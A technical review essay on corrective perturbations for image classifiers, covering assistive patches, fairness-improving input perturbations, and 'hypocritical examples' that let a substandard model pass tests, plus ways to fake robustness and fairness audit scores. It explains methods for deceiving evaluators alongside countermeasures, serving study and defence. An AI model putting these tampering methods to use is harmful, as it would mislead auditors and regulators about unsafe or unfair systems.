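For tests in bad weather, the researchers used AirSim, Microsoft's simulator for drones and other vehicles. They gave optimised textures to a jet, a minibus, a container ship and a lorry, placed each at five locations in a simulated city, and viewed it from 1,000 camera positions per location. The classifier recognised all four objects more often with the new textures, in clear conditions and in simulated snow and fog. It recognised a plain white jet less often than the ordinary one, so a lighter surface alone does not explain the improvement.

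In another simulation, a drone had to land using a model that estimates the landing pad's position from a downward-facing camera. A controller turned each estimate into a velocity command. The drone landed faster and more reliably with an optimised pad, so the method also works for a model that outputs a position instead of a class. *Angelic Patches for Improving Third-Party Object Detector Performance* (2023) extends the idea to object detectors, which must locate each object in the image as well as name it. It reports that patches made with a reversed version of FGSM greatly raise the probability of detection, even under disturbances not known in advance.

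### Transfer to other models

The owner of an object often cannot choose which model will classify it. In *Physical world assistive signals for deep neural network classifiers*, Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2021) suggest that a car manufacturer could make its cars easier for every other company's self-driving system to recognise. They use the term *assistive signal* for any pattern that raises a classifier's confidence in the right class.

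They first changed whole images, using PGD to lower the loss on the true label. On 5,000 ImageNet images, this raised one classifier's accuracy from 68.7% to 89.8% but lowered another's from 80.3% to 77.6%. The changed images also seemed harder to attack, but this apparent gain in robustness is unreliable because two results suggest that the PGD attack was weak. One classifier's accuracy under the PGD attack rose slightly, from 71.7% to 72.5%, when the attack's budget was four times as large. At the larger budget, the one-step attack FGSM reduced the same classifier's accuracy to 34.1%.

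Pestana and colleagues then optimised patches on rendered 3D objects, with 15 views in each batch and varied lighting. They tested five objects from three views each, using the same classifier they had used to train the patches. It classified seven of the 15 views correctly without a patch, seven with patches trained on flat images, and all 15 with patches trained in 3D.

To measure transfer, they trained textures for a car on each of four classifiers and tested every texture on all four. Some of the textures covered the whole car and others left the windows, lights and tyres untouched. Counting the views in which the classifier recognised the car gives the following totals:

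| Texture | Classifier used in training | Other classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Original car | – | 2 of 12 |
| Whole car | 12 of 12 | 17 of 36 |
| Partial, faint | 12 of 12 | 13 of 36 |
| Partial, strong | 12 of 12 | 3 of 36 |

The "other classifiers" column has 36 views because each classifier was tested on textures trained on the other three. The whole-car textures transferred best. Pestana and colleagues noticed that these textures often contained recognisable details, such as door handles and radiator grilles, whereas the partial textures looked more like noise.

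Other classifiers recognised the car less well with the strong partial textures than without them. InceptionV3 recognised the original car from two of the three views, but from none when the car had a strong texture trained on another model. A pattern that helps one company's system can therefore make the car harder for another company's system to recognise. A manufacturer would need to train the pattern on several models, test it on others, and repeat the tests when those models change.

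### The same patch on another object

These corrections require control of the object. The owner knows what the object is and chooses the patch to match, so the patch effectively supplies the label. The same patch on a different object supplies the wrong label.

The linear classifier from earlier illustrates the risk, because a patch that shifts its inputs by fixed amounts adds the same amount to the score whatever else is in the image. Suppose fog lowers the score of a truly positive object from +0.5 to −0.4. A patch over ten of the 100 inputs that adds 1.0 raises the score to +0.6 and corrects the prediction. But the same patch also raises the score of a truly negative object from −0.5 to +0.5, so the classifier now gets that object wrong.

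Adversarial patches show that a small pattern can dominate a deep network's predictions in many different scenes, even though the network is not linear. A patch that makes a classifier predict "toaster" is trained to minimise the loss on that label over images of all kinds, while an unadversarial patch for toasters is trained to minimise the same loss over images of toasters only. The two methods differ mainly in their training images, so their results may be similar.

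Pestana and colleagues recognised this danger and trained each patch only on images of its own class so that it would have little or no effect on other classes. But this training does not penalise an effect on other objects, because the loss never includes images of them. They also covered random parts of the training images so that the patch itself would carry enough information about the class, which could make it more effective on the wrong object.

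The benchmark results of Salman and colleagues also do not establish whether the classifier recognised the object or only the patch. They always pasted the patch for the correct class, so a classifier that ignored the object and recognised only the patch would have scored perfectly. They also let the patch cover any part of the image, including the object.

A more informative test would put each patch on objects from every other class and count how often the classifier predicts the patch's class. Neither Salman and colleagues nor Pestana and colleagues report such a test. A designer could also add a second term to the training loss that penalizes the patch for changing the prediction on an object of another class. This would probably reduce the patch's benefit in fog, because fog obscures the object and leaves the classifier with little information besides the patch.

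### Beneficial perturbations inside the network

Wen, Rios and Itti (2020), in *Beneficial Perturbation Network for Defending Adversarial Examples*, use a similar name for a different method. Their "beneficial perturbations" do not change the input. They are numbers stored in the network's bias units, which add a constant to the output of a layer:

V′ = W·V + b,

where V is the layer's input, W its weights and b the stored perturbation. During training, the method updates W in the usual way, but updates b using only the sign of its gradient, as FGSM does with pixels. In a large image classifier, Wen and colleagues replace the ordinary biases in the last few layers. The extra cost is negligible, because training already computes the necessary gradients.

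Wen and colleagues report that this makes a network more robust even if it trains only on clean images. They explain that the stored perturbation cancels the attacker's, so that

x + δ + b ≈ x,

where x and δ now stand for the image and the attack as they appear inside the network. This can't be the whole explanation, because the network adds the same b to every input. If b cancels the attack on one image, it displaces a clean image by the same amount, and it can't cancel attacks that push in different directions. Any robustness must also depend on the weights that the network learns together with b.

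The published update rule also contradicts the accompanying text, which describes b moving in the direction that lowers the loss. The rule reverses the sign of the adversarial direction and then subtracts the result, so the two minus signs cancel and b moves in the direction that raises the loss. If the formula is right, the method resembles adversarial training, with the weights learning to cope with harmful biases.

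In either case, the method requires training the network, so an operator who must leave an existing model unchanged cannot use it.

### Two measures of fairness

A classifier can be accurate overall and still make more mistakes for one group of people than another. This often happens when the correct answer is correlated with a protected attribute, such as gender or religion, in the training data. If most of the smiling people in the training photographs are women, the classifier may learn to use signs of gender as evidence of a smile.

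Let ŷ be the classifier's answer, y the true label and z the protected attribute. Demographic parity requires the classifier to give the positive answer equally often in both groups:

P(ŷ = 1 | z = −1) = P(ŷ = 1 | z = 1).

Equalised odds requires this to hold separately among people whose true label is positive and among those whose true label is negative:

P(ŷ = 1 | y, z = −1) = P(ŷ = 1 | y, z = 1), for y = −1 and y = 1.

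For example, suppose a smile detector examines photographs of 100 women, 60 of whom are smiling, and 100 men, 40 of whom are smiling:

| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling people labelled "smiling" | 57 of 60 (95%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 0.15 |
| Unsmiling people labelled "smiling" | 6 of 40 (15%) | 3 of 60 (5%) | 0.10 |
| All people labelled "smiling" | 63 of 100 (63%) | 35 of 100 (35%) | 0.28 |

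The last row gives the gap in demographic parity, and the first two show how far the detector is from equalised odds. A perfect detector would satisfy equalised odds but still have a demographic parity gap of 0.20, because more of the women are smiling. Removing that gap would require mistakes, so demographic parity is a questionable goal for a smile detector. It may make sense for decisions such as hiring, where the "true" labels can reflect past discrimination.

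### A generator that hides the protected attribute

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness-aware Adversarial Perturbation Towards Bias Mitigation for Deployed Deep Models*, train a network that alters each photograph so that the person's gender is harder to predict from the classifier's internal features. In this method, called FAAP, a generator G produces the perturbed image x̂ = x + G(x), changing no pixel by more than 0.05 (about 13/255) on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The classifier turns x̂ into internal features h(x̂), and a discriminator D is trained to predict the protected attribute from them.

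Training alternates between the two networks while the classifier stays fixed. The discriminator minimises its cross-entropy loss on the protected attribute,

L_D = CE(D(h(x̂)), z),

and the generator minimises

L_G = −L_D − α · H(D(h(x̂))) + β · CE(ŷ, y).

The first term rewards the generator when the discriminator gets the attribute wrong. The last term keeps the classifier's predictions accurate, and β sets the balance between fairness and accuracy. H is the entropy of the discriminator's prediction, which is highest when it assigns each gender a probability of 50%.

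The entropy term discourages the generator from replacing one gender with the other. The discriminator's loss, L_D, is highest when the discriminator is confidently wrong, so the generator could raise it most by making every woman's features look like a man's and every man's like a woman's. Gender would still not be hidden, because the discriminator could learn to swap its answers.

Training needs the true label and the protected attribute of every photograph. After training, the generator needs only the image.

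Wang and colleagues tested FAAP on two collections of face photographs, CelebA and LFW, with gender as the protected attribute. On CelebA, they used half of the training photographs for the classifier and the other half for FAAP. The results for ordinarily trained classifiers were as follows:

| Task | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smiling | 92.6% → 92.5% | 0.175 → 0.143 | 0.077 → 0.033 |
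| CelebA, attractive | 82.4% → 79.7% | 0.502 → 0.270 | 0.568 → 0.062 |
| CelebA, blond hair | 95.6% → 94.5% | 0.179 → 0.135 | 0.530 → 0.101 |
| LFW, smiling | 90.4% → 89.8% | 0.335 → 0.291 | 0.147 → 0.053 |
| LFW, wavy hair | 78.7% → 78.0% | 0.171 → 0.124 | 0.155 → 0.065 |
| LFW, young | 83.8% → 81.3% | 0.351 → 0.228 | 0.552 → 0.291 |

The equalised odds gap fell by about two thirds on average, while accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points. The demographic parity gap fell by only about a quarter. Part of the remaining parity gap probably reflects real differences between the groups in the photographs, as in the example of the perfect smile detector.

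Retraining the classifier with a fairness penalty is the natural alternative. On the "attractive" task, a retrained classifier had 79.6% accuracy and an equalised odds gap of 0.072, almost the same as the ordinary classifier with FAAP. On the "young" task, the retrained classifier's gap of 0.287 was similar to the gap with FAAP, but its accuracy of 83.9% was 2.5 points higher. An operator who can retrain the model may therefore lose less accuracy for a similar improvement in fairness. Adding FAAP to the retrained classifiers usually narrowed the gaps further, again with some loss of accuracy.

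Wang and colleagues also present heat maps showing that a smile detector relied more on the mouth after the perturbation. They chose these examples from photographs whose predictions FAAP had corrected, so the maps do not show what happened in photographs whose predictions it made worse.

**Models with hidden internals.** Training FAAP requires gradients through the classifier, which a commercial service does not normally provide. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a generator on two of their own smile detectors and sent about 20,000 perturbed CelebA photographs to services run by the Chinese companies Alibaba and Baidu:

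| Service | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 90.2% → 89.9% | 0.177 → 0.148 | 0.095 → 0.037 |
| Baidu | 90.5% → 87.6% | 0.182 → 0.141 | 0.104 → 0.039 |

The fairness gain transferred to both services, but the loss of accuracy was about eleven times as large on Baidu's as on the other. For at least about 570 people in the test, the perturbation changed Baidu's answer from right to wrong. An operator can't predict this loss from surrogate models and has to measure it on the service itself.

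### One trigger for every input

FAAP computes a new perturbation for each photograph. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Reprogramming*, add the same pattern, called a fairness trigger, to every input. For images, the trigger is either a frame around a slightly shrunken photograph or a square patch that covers part of it. For text, it is usually five words at the end. Training minimises

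L_util + λ · L_fair,

where L_util is the ordinary classification loss and L_fair measures how well a discriminator can predict the protected attribute. The discriminator sees only the classifier's answer, or the answer and the true label if the goal is equalised odds. In FAAP, by contrast, it sees the internal features.

A constant pattern can make decisions fairer even though it contains no information about the person. Zhang and colleagues explain that the trigger is a strong but false sign of one group, which outweighs the real signs. Suppose the features in a woman's photograph give odds of 9 to 1 that the person shown is a woman, and those in a man's photograph give odds of 1 to 9. These odds correspond to probabilities of 90% and 10%, so the classifier can in effect treat the two people differently. If a trigger divides both odds by 10,000, the probabilities fall to about 0.09% and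 0.001%. The classifier then treats both people as men, and any remaining difference in its outputs must come from other features.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the violation of equalised odds tends to zero as the trigger becomes a perfect indicator of one group. The proof assumes that the features indicating the label are separate from those indicating the group, and that the classifier's output varies continuously with the evidence. It also assumes that the classifier never trained on the trigger, since it would otherwise have learned to ignore it.

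Their experiments support this explanation. The researchers trained a separate model to recognise the protected attribute and tested it on triggers placed on an otherwise black image. It classified three triggers as male, with probabilities of 80% to 92%. For text, it gave the trigger "paul long course parish body" a 98% probability of being about Christians. Adding those words to a harmless comment about Muslims lowered its predicted toxicity from 0.149 to 0.073.

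The text experiments used Civil Comments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. The image experiments used hair colour in CelebA, with gender as the protected attribute. Selected results show the range of trade-offs:

| Data and trigger | Goal | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, frame | Equalised odds | 96.1% → 95.1% | 0.231 → 0.167 |
| CelebA, patch, strong fairness weight | Equalised odds | 96.1% → 89.0% | 0.231 → 0.121 |
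| Comments, trigger free to blend words | Equalised odds | 92.3% → 91.7% | 0.054 → 0.011 |
| Comments, trigger of real words | Demographic parity | 92.2% → 89.3% | 0.036 → 0.002 |

Zhang and colleagues average the two equalised odds gaps, whereas Wang and colleagues seem to add them, judging by the larger figures in the FAAP tests, so the raw numbers are not comparable. In relative terms, FAAP reduced the equalised odds gap for blond hair by 81% and the frame reduced it by 28%, and each lowered accuracy by about one point. FAAP can adapt to the individual photograph, but it also trained on far more photographs, about 81,000 compared with 1,627 for the frame.

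One advantage of the trigger is that it needs little data. With only a tenth of those 1,627 photographs, the frame still reduced the equalised odds gap from 0.231 to 0.177. It also takes almost no computation to apply, and it worked on a second classifier that differed only in its random starting weights. A trigger moved to another architecture and another task still improved fairness but reduced accuracy more. When Zhang and colleagues estimated gradients from queries alone, accuracy fell sharply.

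Zhang and colleagues' method compares less favourably with simpler methods than their summary suggests. They write that it consistently outperformed four methods that adjust the classifier's answers afterwards. But in their direct comparison on CelebA, one of those methods reduced the demographic parity gap to 0.047 with 91.9% accuracy, while the frame's smallest gap was 0.072, with 91.1% accuracy. In a separate test, the frame reached a gap of 0.066 with 93.5% accuracy, making it more accurate than the simpler method but still less fair. The patch had the smallest gap in the direct comparison, 0.040, with 91.7% accuracy. An operator should therefore try adjusting the answers before trying to perturb the inputs, if each person's group is known when the decision is made.

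### Labels, populations and individuals

Both methods need protected-attribute labels for training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these labels can be hard to obtain and call training without them an open problem. Privacy rules may forbid an operator from collecting them, and a correction trained on gender labels is not guaranteed to improve fairness for groups that those labels leave out.

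The training and test photographs in these experiments, including the photographs sent to the commercial services, also came from the same collections. A change in population can undo part of a correction even if the classifier behaves the same way. Suppose a corrected smile detector labels 90% of smiling people and 10% of unsmiling people as smiling, regardless of gender. If 60% of the women and 40% of the men are smiling, the demographic parity gap is 0.16. If those shares change to 70% and 30%, the gap doubles to 0.32. The detector still satisfies equalised odds, but if faces, lighting or cameras change too, its error rates may begin to differ between women and men.

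Group averages also don't show what happens to individuals. In the smile example, the detector finds 95% of smiling women and 80% of smiling men. The fairness measure would improve equally if the detector found 95% of smiling men or only 80% of smiling women, although the second change would help nobody.

About 11.3% of the comments in Civil Comments are toxic, so a classifier that labels every comment as harmless has 88.7% accuracy and satisfies both fairness measures perfectly. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier with a strong fairness weight for comparison, it reached 88.8% accuracy and a gap of 0.000, so it had almost certainly stopped detecting toxic comments. The trigger of real words came close to the same outcome in its fairest setting. Its accuracy of 89.3% was only 0.6 points higher than labelling every comment as harmless would achieve, while the unchanged model's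 was 3.5 points higher.

A fair evaluation should report each group's error rate before and after the correction, as well as the gap between groups. It should also count the people whose predictions changed from right to wrong. Overall accuracy can stay almost the same even when there are many such people, if the correction fixes a similar number of other predictions.

### Reversing the objective

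The same method could in principle make a classifier less fair. If the generator in FAAP minimised L_D instead of maximising it, it would strengthen the signs of gender in the classifier's features. The generator could detect a person's gender from the photograph and add a matching cue, while the last term of its loss kept overall accuracy high.

Wang and colleagues tested a related reversal in the classifier's training rather than its inputs. They took a training method that normally penalises a classifier for revealing gender and reversed the sign of the penalty's gradient. The equalised odds gap grew on all six tasks. On the "young" task, it rose from 0.552 to 0.838, while accuracy fell only from 83.8% to 83.7%. Accuracy did not fall by more than 1.1 points on any task, so someone who monitored accuracy alone would probably not notice the change. A classifier can therefore become much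 less fair with little loss of accuracy, but the experiment did not test whether a small change to its inputs can have the same effect.

A constant trigger has less scope for harm because it gives everyone the same cue, but it could still widen a gap by bringing scores closer to the decision boundary. Suppose a classifier adds 0.2 to women's scores, subtracts 0.2 from men's, and answers "yes" above zero. A woman and a man whose other features give a score of −1 end up at −0.8 and −1.2, so both get "no". A trigger that adds 1.0 to every score raises these to +0.2 and −0.2, so the woman gets "yes" and the man still gets "no".

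An operator can also misuse the original objective by switching the correction on during a fairness audit and off afterwards. Auditors therefore need to test the complete system as it runs in practice, including any generator or trigger in front of the classifier.

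## Hiding a bad model's mistakes with corrective perturbations

An auditor can test the complete system and still get a false result if someone has altered the test data. A small change to each test image can correct the mistakes of a model too poor to use, so that the model passes its test and then fails in service. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, call the person who makes such changes a false friend and the model substandard, meaning it falls short of the required performance.

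Their definition of a hypocritical example mirrors that of an adversarial example. It starts from an image x with true label y that the classifier f gets wrong. A hypocritical example is then any image x′ for which

f(x′) = y, with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The false friend finds a corrective perturbation by taking y from the test set's labels and running PGD with the sign reversed, as described earlier. Tao and colleagues used 20 steps of size 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.

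For the linear classifier from earlier, a budget of 0.1 per input value can shift the score by up to 1.0. A truly positive input that scores −0.7 can therefore reach +0.3 and count as correct, while one that scores −1.2 can reach only −0.2 and stays wrong. A mistake remains visible only if the score is wrong by more than the false friend can shift it.

### Who could alter the test data

Tao and colleagues describe two scenarios. In the first, a developer collects test images from the internet, as many do, and has people check the labels, which would not reveal a faint perturbation. In the second, a self-driving car may have to pass a test on a designated route before it gets a permit. A false friend posing as a road cleaner could alter a stop sign on that route.

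Both scenarios would require more than the experiments demonstrated. Tao and colleagues computed every perturbation from the finished model's gradients, which a stranger uploading photographs would not normally have. A change to a stop sign would have to work from many angles and distances, though the printed patches and textures described earlier suggest this is possible. The most plausible false friend is therefore someone with access to both the model and the test images, such as a supplier that prepares its own acceptance test.

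A person who has sabotaged the training data would also have a motive to hide the model's mistakes. Critics have objected that ordinary testing would expose the damage from attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy. Tao and colleagues point out that tampering with the test data removes this safeguard.

### Perfect scores from bad models

Tao and colleagues produced substandard models by training classifiers on flawed versions of standard datasets. In one version, they gave every image a random label, which is wrong 90% of the time when there are ten classes. In another, they kept the correct labels but perturbed the images so that the classifier would learn misleading features. In a third, they replaced the images with random pixels. They also tested untrained networks.

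On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 classifier trained on random labels had 9.8% accuracy on clean images, no better than guessing, and 100% on hypocritically perturbed ones. The perturbations raised accuracy from 94.4% to 100% for a ResNet-18 trained on clean data, and from 8.5% to 82.6% for an untrained one.

The same network gave similar results on three other datasets, again with a budget of 8/255. Each cell shows accuracy before and after the perturbation:

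| Training data | SVHN, 10 classes | CIFAR-100, 100 classes | Tiny-ImageNet, 200 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.6% → 99.99% | 76.6% → 99.96% | 64.0% → 100% |
| Random labels | 9.8% → 100% | 1.0% → 99.8% | 0.5% → 99.99% |
| Perturbed images | 41.4% → 100% | 34.8% → 100% | 34.9% → 100% |
| Random pixels | 10.8% → 99.96% | 1.0% → 81.9% | 0.4% → 74.6% |
| None | 10.7% → 55.6% | 1.0% → 7.3% | 0.5% → 4.5% |

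The results for untrained networks depended heavily on the architecture and the random starting weights. On CIFAR-10, corrective perturbations raised the accuracy of a simple fully connected network from 8.6% to 99.6%, but a large WideResNet reached only 40.6%. Tao and colleagues suggest that the starting weights of the deeper networks are poorly scaled.

An untrained network has learned nothing about the images, so its correct answers must come from the perturbation. This is label leakage, as in the tests of ATAC, except that here someone causes it on purpose. A high score on hypocritical examples therefore shows only that small changes can steer the network to any answer the false friend wants.

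Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Amicable Aid*, found the same effect on full-size photographs. Perturbations with a budget of about 13/255 raised the ImageNet accuracy of three pre-trained classifiers from 71–77% to 100%. They then allowed changes so large that people could no longer recognise the images. One of the classifiers, a ResNet50, still gave the original label to 87.6% of them, compared with 76.2% of the clean photographs.

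Kim and colleagues also looked for a single perturbation that would help many images, and found this much harder. The same shift has to move images of different classes into different regions, whereas a universal attack only has to push each image out of its own region. A false friend would therefore normally have to alter each image separately, or at least use a different pattern for each class.

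### Counting the hidden errors

Accuracy on the altered images understates the problem when a model is already accurate. The accuracy of the classifier trained on clean CIFAR-10 images rose by only 5.6 percentage points, even though the perturbations hid all of its errors. Tao and colleagues therefore measure the share of errors that a false friend can hide.

Let R_nat be the classifier's error rate on clean data. Let D be the distribution of all inputs and D⁻ the distribution of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The hypocritical risk R_hyp is the share of inputs for which the classifier gives the right answer somewhere within the budget. Then

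R_hyp(D) = 1 − (1 − R_hyp(D⁻)) · R_nat.

R_hyp(D) is the accuracy an evaluator would measure on the altered data, and R_hyp(D⁻) is the share of errors that the false friend hides. The formula holds because the only errors left are those the false friend could not hide.

Adversarial training reduces this share but leaves it high. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 84.08% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 96.92% on altered ones. Its error rate therefore fell from 15.92% to 3.08%, and

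R_hyp(D⁻) = 1 − 3.08/15.92 ≈ 81%.

On 10,000 test images, the false friend would hide 1,284 of 1,592 errors. For a model trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, the false friend raised accuracy from 81.05% to 95.17%, hiding about 75% of the errors.

These shares are lower limits, because a better search can hide more errors. When Tao and colleagues replaced PGD with a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, the share rose to 83% for the adversarially trained model and 79% for the TRADES model. In another test, they tried to change the predictions for misclassified images to specific classes. The true class was much easier to reach than the others, especially on datasets with many classes. One likely reason is that the true class is often already the classifier's second choice.

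### Why adversarial training helps only indirectly

Adversarial training aims to reduce the adversarial risk R_adv, the share of inputs for which the classifier gives a wrong answer somewhere within the budget. Tao and colleagues show that

R_adv(D) = R_nat + (1 − R_nat) · R_adv(D⁺),

where D⁺ is the distribution of inputs that the classifier gets right. Nothing in this formula depends on whether a perturbation can correct an error. Suppose a classifier gets 20 of 100 images wrong and an attack breaks another 30. Its adversarial risk is 50% whether a false friend could hide all 20 errors or none of them.

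Adversarial training still helps, probably because it makes the network less sensitive to small changes in general. A more direct approach is to train for stability. The stability risk R_sta is the share of inputs for which a perturbation can change the classifier's answer, whether that answer was right or wrong:

R_sta(D) = (1 − R_nat) · R_adv(D⁺) + R_nat · R_sta(D⁻).

Any perturbation that corrects a wrong answer also changes it, so R_sta(D⁻) is at least as large as R_hyp(D⁻). A low stability risk therefore limits how many errors a false friend can hide. If a classifier gets 20% of images wrong and perturbations can change its answer on only 10% of all images, they can hide at most half of its errors.

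### Countermeasures and their cost

TRADES trains for stability by minimising

CE(p(x), y) + λ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x_sta)).

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. In the second, p(x) gives the network's predicted probabilities for the clean image x, and x_sta is the nearby image whose prediction differs most from p(x). KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures that difference, and a larger λ puts more weight on stability.

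Tao and colleagues designed a second method, THRM, specifically against false friends. It replaces x_sta with x_hyp, the nearby image with the lowest loss on the true label. This penalises the network when the most favourable perturbation would change its prediction. The results on CIFAR-10 show the cost of each method:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on hypocritically perturbed images | Errors hidden |
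|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 0.00% | 100.00% | 100% |
| PGD adversarial training | 84.08% | 51.98% | 96.92% | 81% |
| TRADES, λ = 6 | 81.05% | 53.32% | 95.17% | 75% |
| TRADES, λ = 100 | 65.82% | 47.78% | 79.30% | 39% |
| THRM, λ = 40 | 81.19% | 40.80% | 94.18% | 69% |
| THRM, λ = 100 | 73.65% | 43.56% | 85.85% | 46% |
| ℓ∞-distance network | 56.66% | 37.24% | 77.06% | 47% |

At a clean accuracy of about 81%, perturbations can hide fewer of THRM's errors than of TRADES's, but THRM's robust accuracy is 12.5 points lower. Tao and colleagues recommend THRM if false friends are the only concern and TRADES if attackers are also a concern. TRADES also keeps more of its accuracy when the training data has been sabotaged. When they trained on the perturbed images with λ = 5, clean accuracy was 80.8% with TRADES and 15.4% with THRM.

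The countermeasures expose more errors, but they don't make a well-trained model's measured score more accurate. With ordinary training, the false friend inflates accuracy by 5.6 points. With TRADES at λ = 100, it inflates accuracy by 13.5 points, because the model makes six times as many errors and the false friend can still hide 39% of them.

Hypocritical risk is also a poor target by itself, since a classifier that gives the same answer to every input has no errors that a perturbation can hide. Tao and colleagues construct a two-class task in which the most accurate classifier gets one input in eight wrong, and perturbations can hide all its errors. A classifier that always answers "positive" has no errors that perturbations can hide, but it gets three inputs in eight wrong.

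The last row of the table is a type of network that comes with a guarantee. Each unit in an ℓ∞-distance network computes

‖x − w‖∞ + b,

the largest difference between any of its inputs and the corresponding stored value, plus a constant. If every pixel changes by at most ε, no unit's output can change by more than ε, and neither can any class score. A perturbation can therefore raise the true class's score by ε and lower the winning wrong class's score by ε. If the wrong class leads by more than 2ε, which is 0.063 for a budget of 8/255, no perturbation within the budget can hide the error.

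This guarantee covered about 37% of the network's errors. PGD hid 47%, and a stronger search might hide the remaining 16%. Tao and colleagues overstate the protected share as nearly half. The network also misclassifies 43% of clean images, so few developers would choose it. TRADES with λ = 80 had higher clean accuracy (66.5%), and PGD hid a smaller share of its errors (41%), but it offers no guarantee.

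A similar penalty may also improve ordinary robustness. In *Squeeze Training for Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2022) study "collaborative examples", nearby images with a very low loss, around every training image instead of only the misclassified ones. Their method penalises the difference between the network's predictions for the worst and best nearby images. On CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy by more than one percentage point over the best earlier methods that used no extra data. Narrowing this difference should also make errors harder to hide, but robust accuracy does not measure this effect.

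All these methods depend on the developer's cooperation. A supplier who plans to tamper with the test has no reason to train a model that resists tampering, and a buyer who requires such training has to check that it took place.

### Hypocritical perturbations in training data

Adversarial training can also fail if someone has added hypocritical perturbations to the training data. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, explain this with a simple two-class problem. One feature indicates the class strongly, and many others indicate it weakly. Suppose each weak feature has an average value of +0.01 for positive inputs and −0.01 for negative ones, and both the false friend and the later attacker have a budget of 0.02:

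1. The false friend raises the weak features of positive training inputs to +0.03.
2. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.02 lowers them to +0.01 at worst. They still point to the right class, so the classifier learns to rely on them.
3. At test time, the weak features are back at +0.01. An attack with a budget of 0.02 lowers them to −0.01, and they now point to the wrong class.

In this example, adversarial training needs a budget of 0.03 to make the classifier ignore the weak features. For any dataset, a budget of 2ε is enough, because the altered image is within ε of the original, so every image within ε of the original is within 2ε of the altered one. Tao and colleagues found that about 1.5ε to 1.75ε worked best in practice.

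### Transfer to unknown models

A false friend without access to the target model would have to compute the perturbations on another model. The 2020 paper left open whether such perturbations would transfer to the target, and nobody appears to have tested this directly on substandard models.

The closest evidence comes from people who perturb their own images before publishing them so that later attacks fail. In *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024) compute the perturbation on one adversarially trained network, using labels predicted by a separate classifier. They take one step that lowers the loss, then compute an attack and move the image in the opposite direction. Reversing an attack transferred better than only lowering the loss, which tended to overfit to the network used.

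Wang and colleagues report that, across 11 other models, clean accuracy was 3.7 points higher and robust accuracy 5 points higher than with earlier methods of this kind. They also report that JPEG compression and diffusion purification did not remove the protection, so an auditor cannot rely on either to clean a suspect test set. A false friend who knows the true labels could raise accuracy further. However, Wang and colleagues state that their method does not work for models without robust training. The gains are also far smaller than the jump from 9.8% to 100% with full access.

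### Faked robustness scores

An evaluator might try to expose hidden errors by measuring robust accuracy instead of clean accuracy. Tao and colleagues left open whether a false friend could fake this too. The answer seems to be yes, judging by Moon, An and Song (2021), in *Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks*. They alter an image so that the classifier keeps its original prediction even under attack. If x is the original image and c(x) the classifier's prediction for it, they look for an altered image x_r that minimises

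max L(x_r + δ, c(x)), over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

while keeping x_r within ε of x. In the linear example, raising a correct score from +0.5 to +1.5 beforehand would give the input enough margin to withstand the attack.

Moon and colleagues' corrective perturbations raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier under AutoAttack from 51.68% to 81.70%, with a budget of 8/255 for both the perturbation and the attack. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, accuracy rose from 27.52% to 47.14%. They intended the method as a defence, and these results assume an attacker who doesn't know that the images have been changed. An evaluator given a doctored test set also doesn't know about the changes.

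Even robustness certificates do not prevent corrective perturbations from hiding a model's mistakes. With randomised smoothing, these perturbations raised the share of CIFAR-10 images certified at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 from 55.58% to 77.95%. The certificates are mathematically valid, but they apply to the area around the altered images, and the deployed model will receive unaltered ones.

Ordinary photo editing can have a similar but weaker effect. In *Fast Preemptive Robustification*, Liang and Pun (2026) sharpened images with a single 3 × 3 filter, using no model or labels, and report that this reduced the success rate of transferred attacks by 12.7%. They found that attack perturbations averaged over ten classifiers tended to weaken an image's fine detail, which sharpening strengthens in advance. Two laboratories could therefore measure different robustness for the same model just because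 one sharpened its test images.

### Faked fairness scores

Altering individual records may not be the best way to fake a fairness score. In a typical audit, the company chooses a sample of its data, and an auditor computes the fairness measure on it. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of manipulating the sample on seven tabular datasets. They measured disparate impact, the lower of two groups' rates of positive decisions divided by the higher. Regulators often require a ratio of at least 0.8.

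One approach used gradients to change the records, much as a corrective perturbation changes pixels. Statistical tests that compared the sample with the full data usually detected these changes, because the altered records contained combinations of values that the original data did not. Approaches that kept real records but chose them selectively or replaced some with similar ones were much harder to detect.

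On a set of US income records with a true ratio of 0.67, the highest ratio that went undetected was 0.75 with altered records and 0.95 with selective sampling. Both samples were a tenth the size of the full data. When the samples were twice as large, none with altered records went undetected, and selective sampling reached only 0.84.

A larger sample makes manipulation easier to detect because its approval rates vary less by chance. Suppose a company approves 30% of women and 45% of men. In a sample of 100 women and 100 men, it could present 38 approved women and 40 approved men, for a ratio of 0.95. Each count is within two standard deviations of the number expected from an honest sample. With 1,000 of each, the same approval rates would require 380 approved women instead of about 300, a difference of more than five standard deviations.

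How much manipulation goes undetected also depends on the data. In employment records with a true ratio of 0.30, the best undetected sample reached only 0.37. In simulated bank fraud cases, the ratio went from 0.35 to a perfect 1.0, and doubling the sample size reduced this to 0.80.

### Controlling the test data

There seems to be no public case of anyone using hypocritical perturbations to pass a real acceptance test or climb a public benchmark. Lafargue and colleagues cite a related fraud, in which Volkswagen built cars that detected emissions tests and temporarily complied with the limits. Hypocritical perturbations instead alter the test inputs and leave the model unchanged.

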